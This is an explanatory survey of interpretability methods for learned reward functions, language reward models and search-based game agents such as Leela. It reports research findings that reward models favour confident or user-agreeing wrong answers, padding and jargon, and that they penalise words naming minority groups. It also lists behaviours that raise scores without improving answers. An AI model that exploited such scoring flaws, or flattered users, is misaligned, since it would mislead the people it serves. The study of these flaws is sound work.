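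Seaquest and Breakout both display a score, but they update it at different times. Seaquest changes the number in the same frame that the reward arrives, so a network that sees four frames can predict the reward by checking whether the display's pixels have changed, even if it can't read the digits. Breakout changes the number one step later, too late to help with the prediction, so the network had to learn something about the ball.

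Michaud and colleagues then erased the display and ran the same trained functions again. The Breakout function still returned 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest function's output became much noisier. These results confirmed what the maps had suggested about both games. They advise researchers who test reward learning on Atari games to remove the display, because real tasks don't show a running total of the reward.

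### Different rewards can train similar agents

In a world that Michaud and colleagues built with two goals, each in a corner, agents trained on the gridworld function did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The function returned about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative numbers elsewhere, while the true rewards were 1 and 0. Reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else, so the agents learned to do it.

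The function could fail badly in other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. Their learned function would reward the agent for touching the object, because no goal would then be visible, though the true reward would be zero.

They also trained agents on the Atari games and measured how much of the true reward each one earned:

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
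|---|---|---|
| Breakout with display | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout without display | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest with display | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest without display | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display made the Seaquest function's output noisy, but the agent trained on it still earned 76% of what it had earned before. In Breakout, where the function's output had not changed, the agent earned only 63% of its earlier total. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so part of each loss must have some other cause, and the table gives no margins of error. Still, the maps did not predict which agent's earnings would fall more. Even in the unaltered games, agents trained on the learned functions earned only about 40% as much as agents trained on the true reward, and neither map indicated this.

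Part of the explanation is mathematical. Some changes to a reward function alter nearly all its outputs without altering which behaviour is best. The best-known example is potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent moves from square A to square B and then to the goal, where it earns 1 and the game ends. Let Φ be 5 for B and 0 for the other two squares, and let γ be 1. The rewards for the two moves change from 0 and 1 to 5 and −4, but their sum is still 1. The agent can't build up reward by moving back and forth between A and B, because each move back to A gives −5.

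The same cancellation happens on any route. Each step adds γΦ for the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts that amount. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does. But a saliency map of R′ would strongly mark every feature that affects Φ, even though none of them changes the agent's best behaviour.

Multiplying every reward by 100 is equally harmless, though it makes every gradient 100 times as steep. But a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can completely change what the agent does. Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing methods are conservative, because they detect major differences along with many irrelevant ones.

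One suggestion is to build on EPIC, which measures the distance between reward functions, ignoring differences due to shaping and rescaling. But EPIC needs a true reward function for comparison, and developers learn a reward function when they can't write down the true one.

### From pixels to words

The reward functions in widest use today score text. A reward model takes a user's prompt and an answer and returns one number, and developers use it to train chatbots. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Training fits the scores r₁ and r₂ of the two answers to this formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

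probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 20 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing. A single score of +4 therefore has no fixed meaning, and explanations have to compare answers to the same prompt.

Here the features are words, and deleting them one at a time, as Stockfish did with chess pieces, produces broken sentences. Researchers instead have a language model rewrite the answer. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) defines 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o identified the relevant words and then rewrote the text around them, making the higher-scoring answer worse or the lower-scoring answer better. Jiang and colleagues then checked whether the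 reward model's preference flipped.

The test covered three fairly small reward models, with 150 pairs of answers from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, 69% and 80% of the pairs had at least one rewrite of each answer that flipped the preference. In the third, which had much longer answers, 33% did. Rewrites that didn't target an attribute flipped the preference in this way for at most 26% of pairs.

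The share of flips for each attribute gives a profile of what a model is sensitive to. On prompts about harmful topics, one of the three models was most sensitive to harmlessness, refusal to answer, sensitivity and neutrality. It was the only one whose training data included those prompts, which is good evidence that the profiles reflect something real.

The individual examples were less reassuring. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, this model correctly preferred the answer that avoided the question, but making that answer disrespectful or factually wrong raised its score. Adding advice on spotting a winning dog to the worse answer also raised its score, in one case above the better answer's. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful rewrites in two larger models with 8 billion parameters.

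Counting flips has a weakness, because whether a preference flips depends on how far apart the two answers were to begin with. *DynaCF* (2026) measures the size of the change as well. With the original margin m and the margin after the rewrite m′,

m = R(better answer) − R(worse answer)

m′ = R(rewritten better answer) − R(worse answer)

change = |m − m′|, and the preference flips if m′ < 0

A rewrite that lowers the better answer's score by 1 flips the preference if the original margin was 0.5, but not if it was 4. The rewrites in *DynaCF* change surface properties such as formatting and tone but keep the content, so a large change in score suggests that the reward model relies on a shortcut.

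### Why changing one attribute changes others

All these comparisons assume that a rewrite changes only the intended attribute. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant and change nothing else. One review began "It wsa great to see", and the reward model scored it −7.6. The rewritten review began "Great to see" and scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the 2-point difference can't be attributed to the opening letter alone.

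Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the original attribute, and the comparison leaves out the original text:

estimated effect = R(rewritten twice) − R(rewritten once)

When GPT-4o rewrote the review again so that it began with "It", the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is 0, as it should be. Both texts had passed through GPT-4o, and neither had typos. Across all the reviews, the double rewrite kept the estimated effect near zero as typos became more frequent, while the single rewrite made the vowel look more and more harmful.

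Reber and colleagues proved that the average of these differences is correct under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds a vowel as when it removes one. The second is that the score is a sum of separate contributions, so typos must lower it by the same amount with or without the attribute. As in the product example, an interaction between typos and the attribute invalidates the calculation.

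The first assumption is harder to accept when the attributes are related in meaning. A more helpful answer usually contains more information, so it is also longer, and making it less helpful shortens it again. Rewriting twice therefore can't cancel the difference in length. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that words like "helpful" are ambiguous, so changing the instruction to the rewriter slightly changes the attribute being measured.

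### Do reward models prefer long answers?

The most familiar complaint about reward models is that they favour long answers, but the measured size of this bias depends on what researchers hold constant. The simplest method compares the average scores of long and short answers, which mixes the effect of length with that of everything that tends to accompany it. Using double rewrites instead, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on several leading models. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. By their measure, a reward model designed to correct this bias had also improved less than it seemed to, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

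Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also used double rewrites but still found models preferred the padded version of an answer 60.1% of the time. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead held correctness constant while varying length. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with either a short correct answer, averaging 171 words, or a long one, averaging 477. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually picked it when it was long. Several newer models were more likely to reject the correct answer when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

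So no single answer holds for all reward models. A dependence on length may not even be a mistake, since people sometimes prefer more detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this by asking people to judge the same pairs. They studied five attributes, with 100 prompts for each and three human votes per pair.

The reward models scored answers with list formatting higher 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred the lists too, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of these pairs. For vague answers and answers full of jargon, they differed on over 50%, which is no better than chance. Sensitivity analysis alone would have ranked list formatting as the worst problem, and human votes were needed to find that vagueness and jargon were worse.

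They traced some of these preferences to the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, the people who labelled the data chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, a small imbalance compared with the models' strong preference for it. Retraining on pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

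### Fixed phrases and single words

Researchers can avoid the side effects of rewriting by making changes that don't require a rewriter. Fein and colleagues added a fixed phrase to otherwise identical answers, so that "The answer is" became "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Across five reward models, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Training an agent on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

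In another test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues used only questions that each reward model got right without the suggestion, so the suggestion should not have changed its preference. The models still favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Fein and colleagues could reduce the effects of length and hedging by removing a single direction from the network's internal activity. This didn't work for agreement with the user, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

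In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and these models have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. This method also needs no rewriter, and because it tests every one-token answer to this prompt, the results don't depend on a researcher's choice of example answers.

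The average score ranged from about −30 to +17 across models, another sign that the raw numbers have no common scale. The rankings also differed, even between two models from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, such as ".assertFalse" at −11.43.

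That model gave its second-lowest score, −11.31, to "homosexuals". Several other names for minority groups also scored very low. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers in the training data, often in hateful text, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves. That would be a textbook spurious feature, and a chatbot trained with such a reward model could learn to avoid mentioning these groups at all.

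The wording of the question also mattered. When the prompt asked for the "greatest" thing, eight of the ten models separated positive words from each other more sharply than negative ones. With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal clearly. A few answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both prompts. After allowing for how positive or negative each word was, common words still scored higher than rare ones in five models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A word's frequency shouldn't affect how good an answer it is, so Christian and colleagues suspect that this bias towards common words comes from the language models that developers had turned into reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) followed up with controlled training experiments and traced differences in values to those original models.

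One-word answers such as ".assertFalse" are unusual inputs, and their scores may be a poor guide to how the model scores a full paragraph. The low scores for words naming minority groups are more worrying because those words do occur in ordinary answers. But measuring their effect there requires longer texts, which brings back the problems of rewriting.

### Explanations without a list of attributes

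Jiang and colleagues could find only dependences on their 15 attributes, and Bharadwaj and colleagues only on five. Newer methods let a language model propose what to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had one suggest possible biases and refine them over several rounds. Besides known biases, the search found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with invented content and answers with redundant spaces, a bias few researchers would have thought to test for.

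In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write such explanations for individual pairs of answers. Each explanation names a behaviour that is stronger in the higher-scoring answer, such as breaking a solution into steps. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become examples for further training.

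He and colleagues evaluated the method on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. These are the ranges across the three:

| Source of the explanations | Passed both tests |
|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o without special training | 35–38% |
| Trained explainer | 38–48% |

Training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. However, 82% to 92% of the time, the trained explainer's statements correctly predicted which answer the reward model had preferred. A statement can predict the preference because the behaviour it describes accompanies whatever raised the score, so the prediction rate alone would have made the explanations look much better than they were.

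The rewriter may have caused some of the failures. He and colleagues told it to preserve unrelated content, including errors, but they compared each rewrite with the original answer, as in the single-rewrite method that wrongly attributed an effect of typos to vowels. If the rewriter polishes every answer it rewrites, adding a behaviour will seem to work too often and removing one too rarely. In most of their results, adding succeeded more often than removing, which is the pattern such polishing would produce.

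They then examined 50 pairs scored by one reward model and identified six behaviours that might raise a score without improving the answer:

- padding the answer with repetition
- using more formal language
- repeating the user's own details
- adding neighbouring topics
- using firmer wording
- giving precise-looking ranges of uncertainty

"I'm not entirely sure" lowered scores in Fein and colleagues' tests, whereas "80–90% confidence" may raise them. The two studies used different reward models, but neither result shows that a model rewards or penalises uncertainty in general.

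As a practical check, He and colleagues added the six behaviours to answers that people had rejected and retrained the reward models to keep scoring those answers lower. On a benchmark of tricks that exploit reward models, the score of the model they had examined rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so most of that gain didn't depend on the explanations. On a second benchmark, which tests for biases in judging, the targeted data raised the model's score from 69.0% to 74.5%, while the ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%.

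## Agents that search: why a line of play is easier to explain than a number

A reward model keeps no record of how it reached a score, so He and colleagues had to propose reasons themselves and test each one with rewritten answers. A program that searches can record the moves it considered, the replies it predicted and the score at the end of each line. People can use this record to inspect much of the program's decision, although the scores are no easier to explain.

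### A tree with two moves

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. An evaluation function scores the four resulting positions, the leaves of the tree, in pawns from White's side:

| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 |

Like Shannon's search, the program picks the move with the highest of these lowest scores, a rule called minimax:

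value = max(min(0.3, 0.9), min(−0.5, 2.0)) = max(0.3, −0.5) = 0.3

White therefore plays A. If a player asks why not B, the program can show the single reply that leads to −0.5. The player can set up the board, play B and the reply, and judge the result, and a player who thinks White is fine there knows which step to dispute.

The answer consists of chess moves, which the player already understands, and it compares A with B, as the player asked. The +0.3 alone has no steps to check and gives no information about B. Shapley values would divide the +0.3 among the pieces, and SARFA could mark the pieces that matter to the choice of A, but neither would show the reply that rules out B.

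If the player then asks why that reply scores −0.5, the reason is not in the record, which ends there. It can only be found in the evaluation function. A deeper search would replace the −0.5 with the scores of later positions, but the player could ask the same question about those, until a line reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result.

The tree does show how much the choice depends on the −0.5 score. A is ahead by 0.8 pawns, so B would be the better move only if that score were more than 0.8 too low. A gradient would not show this, because the value of 0.3 has a slope of 1 with respect to the +0.3 leaf and 0 with respect to the other three, including the −0.5 that rules out B.

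### What a readable tree leaves out

To justify A, the program needs both of Black's replies to A, which show that A is worth at least 0.3, and one good reply to B. It doesn't need the position scored +2.0. Chess engines save time by skipping such positions, a technique called alpha-beta pruning. Pruning never changes the choice of move, but if a player asks what happens after Black's other reply to B, the program may have no record of it.

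The necessary part of the tree also grows quickly. If each side always has 30 legal moves, the program needs all 30 replies to its chosen move and one reply to each of the other 29, which makes 59 positions out of 900. The minimum rises to 1,799 out of 810,000 when the search looks two moves ahead for each side, and to about 1.6 million when it looks four moves ahead for each.

Nobody can read a tree of that size, so programs usually show only the principal variation, the line in which both sides play the best moves the search found. This line is easy to replay, but it leaves out Black's other replies and the reasons for rejecting White's other moves, so it only partly justifies the choice of move.

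### When the search averages its scores

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use Monte Carlo tree search, which looks further ahead in some lines than in others. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes how this works in Leela. The policy suggests which moves to explore, and the value network scores each position the search reaches. The search visits a move more often if the policy gives it a higher probability or if it leads to better scores, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

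In the basic version, a move's value is the average over all the visits that passed through it. In the two-move tree, equal visits to every leaf would give A an average of 0.6 and B an average of 0.75, so B would look better. If a share q of B's visits goes to the reply that scores −0.5, B's average is

−0.5q + 2.0(1 − q) = 2 − 2.5q

This falls below 0.6 once q exceeds 56%. If the search also concentrates on Black's better reply to A, A's average approaches 0.3 and q has to exceed 68%. A good search raises q past this threshold by sending more and more visits to Black's best replies. But "B averaged +0.1 over 5,000 visits" is a weaker explanation than a named reply, because the average mixes that reply with ones Black would never choose.

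Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* that the search tree alone contains relatively little information, most of which is hard to present readably. Their program therefore also uses statistics from common extensions of the algorithm. It runs in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, and needs no game-specific knowledge.

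One extension records when the search has proved a win or a loss. In one Breakthrough position, the average for the chosen move corresponded to a 73% chance of winning, but the search had already proved that the move wins. The program could therefore give the winning line H6–H7, E3–E2, H7–G8. This explanation doesn't depend on an evaluation function, because the proof is based on finished games.

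The averages can also mislead in Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row. The program described one position as balanced, yet it labelled 89 of the 221 moves as highly likely wins and 84 as highly likely losses. It chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although another move had an estimate of 100%. The chosen move had received 1,111 of the 4,671 visits, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the others, so the extreme estimates probably came from only a few simulated games. The explanation was correct that the program had not chosen by win probability, but a reader could easily mistake the 100% for a reliable estimate.

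### Turning a tree into sentences

Other researchers let users ask questions about the tree. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built an explainer for dispatchers who assign passengers to vehicles. It translates a question about late arrival into a formula such as

AG(estimated time ≤ requested time + allowed delay)

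AG means that the condition must hold in every future state on every path in the tree. The explainer checks the formula and reports the result in words. In one example, based on about 150 simulated futures, it predicted an average delay of 23 minutes, mainly because the vehicle would probably make four other stops first. In a survey, 82 participants rated these explanations above two alternatives for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and reliability. The ratings reflect participants' own impressions, so they don't establish that participants understood the plans better.

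A dispatcher may ask about an option the search barely explored. The explainer can then extend the tree from that option before answering. The extra search helps to assess the option, but the program did not have this evidence when it chose, so the evidence can't be part of the reason for its choice.

Language models let people ask questions more freely but can introduce errors. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate free-form questions into logic and write the answers. On 620 questions, the framework raised Llama 3.1's factual-consistency score from 26% to 68%, so the answers were far from reliable even with the logic checks.

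In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) dropped the logic and had a language model explain the recorded tree directly. They tested it on 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake, and 15 of the explanations passed every check. The checks were mainly for whether an explanation mentioned the right items, not whether its reasoning was sound.

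Their sample explanation gives a high risk of 34.1% as the reason the agent rejected moving down, then gives the risk of the same move as 78.4%. The risk for the chosen move, left, is 58.4%, so the first figure would make moving down the safer option. A user who sees only the sentences can't tell which figure matches the tree.

### Five experts and thirteen lost games

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) investigated whether people can find mistakes in a search tree when they see the tree itself. They used Tug of War, a game they built on the StarCraft II engine. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march along two lanes and attack the enemy's bases. New soldiers appear every 30 seconds, and before each wave a player can buy buildings in only one lane.

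The agent used three learned components. A transition model predicted the state of the game at the next wave, an action ranker selected the actions worth considering, and an evaluation function estimated the chance of winning. The tree looked two waves ahead. For the first wave it combined 20 of the agent's actions with 10 of the opponent's, and for the second it combined 5 with 3:

20 · 10 · 5 · 3 = 3,000 leaves

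This pruning is riskier than alpha-beta pruning. The agent could have tens of thousands of possible actions, and if the ranker missed a good one, that action would not appear in the tree.

Three developers of the system and two designers of the agent spent about four hours together examining 13 games that the agent had lost. The interface first showed the principal variation and let them open alternatives. They learned little from early decisions, because most actions had the same estimated chance of winning. They concentrated on decisions just before that estimate fell suddenly, and on those where it varied sharply between actions.

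They found several predictions that broke the rules of the game:

- A badly damaged base regained health, which is impossible in Tug of War.
- Both players bought buildings only in the top lane, but their choice there changed the predicted number of soldiers in the bottom lane.
- The opponent had two soldiers of a type that none of its buildings could produce.
- The agent's base had practically no health left, so the game should have ended, but the tree continued for another wave and gave the agent a chance of winning.

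In the last case, the false score travelled back up the tree, and the agent ranked a losing line above an arguably better one. Anyone who knew the rules could recognise these mistakes, because each appeared as a step in a predicted game. A heat map of the final value would not have shown these steps.

Because the first mistake was easy to describe, the team wrote a script to look for it in every tree from six lost games. In four of those games, just before losing, the agent predicted that a base would regain health. The researchers don't report running the script on games the agent won, so this result doesn't establish that the mistake caused the losses.

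The tree was less useful for understanding the evaluation function. The team compared two nearly identical lines of play that led to nearly identical states. The function predicted that the agent would win by destroying the enemy's top base in one and the bottom base in the other. This looked wrong, but the team could not tell from the tree why the evaluations differed. Comparing the function's outputs for two similar inputs was in effect a small sensitivity analysis.

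Lam and colleagues present their work as a case study. Its participants had built the system themselves, and it had no comparison group. It therefore shows that experts can find real mistakes in a tree, but not that a tree works better than a heat map. Lam and colleagues also warn that flaws are very hard to find without a procedure for choosing where to look.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

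The team could notice the flip between the two bases because the agent split its chance of winning by how it expected to win. A single total could have been about the same for both states. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had tested this kind of split, called reward decomposition, on people with no training in AI two years earlier, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019).

Let Q(s, a) be the future reward an agent expects if it takes action a in state s. When the total reward is a sum of several types, the agent can learn a separate prediction for each type c:

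Q_c(s, a) = expected value of [ R_c now + γ · R_c one step later + γ² · R_c two steps later + … ]

R_c is the reward of type c, and γ is the discount factor. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the predictions add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = sum over c of Q_c(s, a)

Suppose an agent must attack one of two targets. These values are invented:

| Predicted reward | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 |
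|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +40 | +30 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +100 | +50 |
| Harm to friendly forts | −50 | −10 |
| Harm to towns and cities | −30 | −10 |
| Total | +60 | +60 |

The two totals are equal, but the agent predicts larger gains and larger losses for target 1. These numbers divide the score among the outcomes it is supposed to predict, whereas a heat map divides it among the inputs. They require no baseline, and their names come from the game's rewards.

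The split has to be part of the agent's design, and the rewards have to come in several types. In chess, the agent has only the result of the game to predict. Leela's value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which is more informative than one number but doesn't show how material or king safety contributed. Each bar is also the output of a learned function, so the table doesn't show why harm to friendly forts comes to −50.

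Anderson and colleagues used six reward types in a simple game where the agent attacks one of four quadrants of a map at each decision. They recruited 124 people, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The saliency maps came from perturbations that made sense in the game, such as removing a tank or changing an object's health by 30%.

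At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw its choice and their group's explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions:

| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
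| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

In all three comparisons, the people who saw more explanation scored higher. Of the four groups, only the one that saw both explanations did significantly better than the control group. The evidence for reward bars is stronger than the evidence for saliency maps, but the two seem to have contributed different things.

Reward bars helped some people notice a flaw in the agent's predictions. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side, even when it was going to attack only enemies. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, and its predictions still included the penalties for those attacks. All eight participants who noticed this had seen reward bars.

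Saliency maps may have helped people see that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps. That is weak evidence, because about half of all participants saw the maps, so chance alone would produce 10 or more out of 15 about 15% of the time.

Neither saliency maps nor reward bars reliably helped people predict the agent's next move, and nobody's predictions improved over the session. At the tenth decision, everyone who had only reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because the agent's own health was decisive and only the saliency maps emphasised it. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

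Reward bars can make a value easier to understand, but they compete for the reader's attention like any other display. The study compared two ways of explaining a value, and no group saw a search tree, so it can't settle whether people understand a line of play better than a number.

### Look-ahead inside a network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence that Leela's policy network sometimes considers lines of play, even when given one position at a time with no external search. The contrast between a search and a score may therefore not always hold.

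In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network recognises the knight move by looking ahead, it should hold information about the later rook move to h4. Researchers can test this because the network has a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares in each of its 15 layers.

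Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which works like this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that another move becomes best. Run the network on this altered position and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
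4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

They did this for about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where White's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential of 61 other squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. This comparison excluded the first move's landing square and the square that differed in the altered position.

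They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A small probe could also read the landing square of White's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

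A heat map of the inputs would not show this line. It would probably mark the knight, the rook and Black's king, but a network that had only memorised a typical mating pattern might depend on the same pieces. The map doesn't show the order of moves, and it covers only the current position, so it can't show the rook's later arrival on h4. Activation patching is also a form of sensitivity analysis, but it changes the network's intermediate results instead of its inputs.

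Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles with a single winning line, so their results don't show that the network looks ahead in every position. They measured effects on move probabilities and did not test whether the value output, which shares most of the network, depends on the same look-ahead.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to White's third and fourth moves, though the evidence for the fourth was weak. He also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines. Disrupting the later move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, which suggests it was evaluating both lines. But Cruz accepts that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

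Both studies found little direct effect from patching squares that only Black's replies would use. Probes found some information about those replies, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter. But in the two-move tree, a reply by Black explains why the search rejects B, and researchers have not yet extracted that kind of refutation from Leela's network.

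*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decoded planned movements square by square from the internal state of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The plans often contained mistakes, though far fewer in the planned movements of the boxes than in the agent's own. This record is more useful than a heat map of the screen, but researchers had to reconstruct it with probes, whereas a search program can save its tree.

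### A line the network finds but doesn't play

Even a correctly decoded line may not explain the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined the moves Leela's policy network would output if it stopped at each layer. It found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles under nearly the same filters.

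The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions. The later move's square was again unusually important, and a probe could identify White's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered its activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that a preference for safe play overrides many of the solutions, though the researchers don't know exactly how the network implements that preference.

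In a minimax search, the rule for choosing a move is explicit, so a player can follow it from the leaf scores to the decision. But someone who decoded the winning line in a forgotten puzzle would predict the wrong move, because the policy chose a different one. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's move, so a search that compared just those two positions would have picked the correct move.

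On the forgotten puzzles, the search used in Leela's training made an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The full engine also solves these puzzles if it has enough time, and its search tree then contains a winning line that a player can replay.
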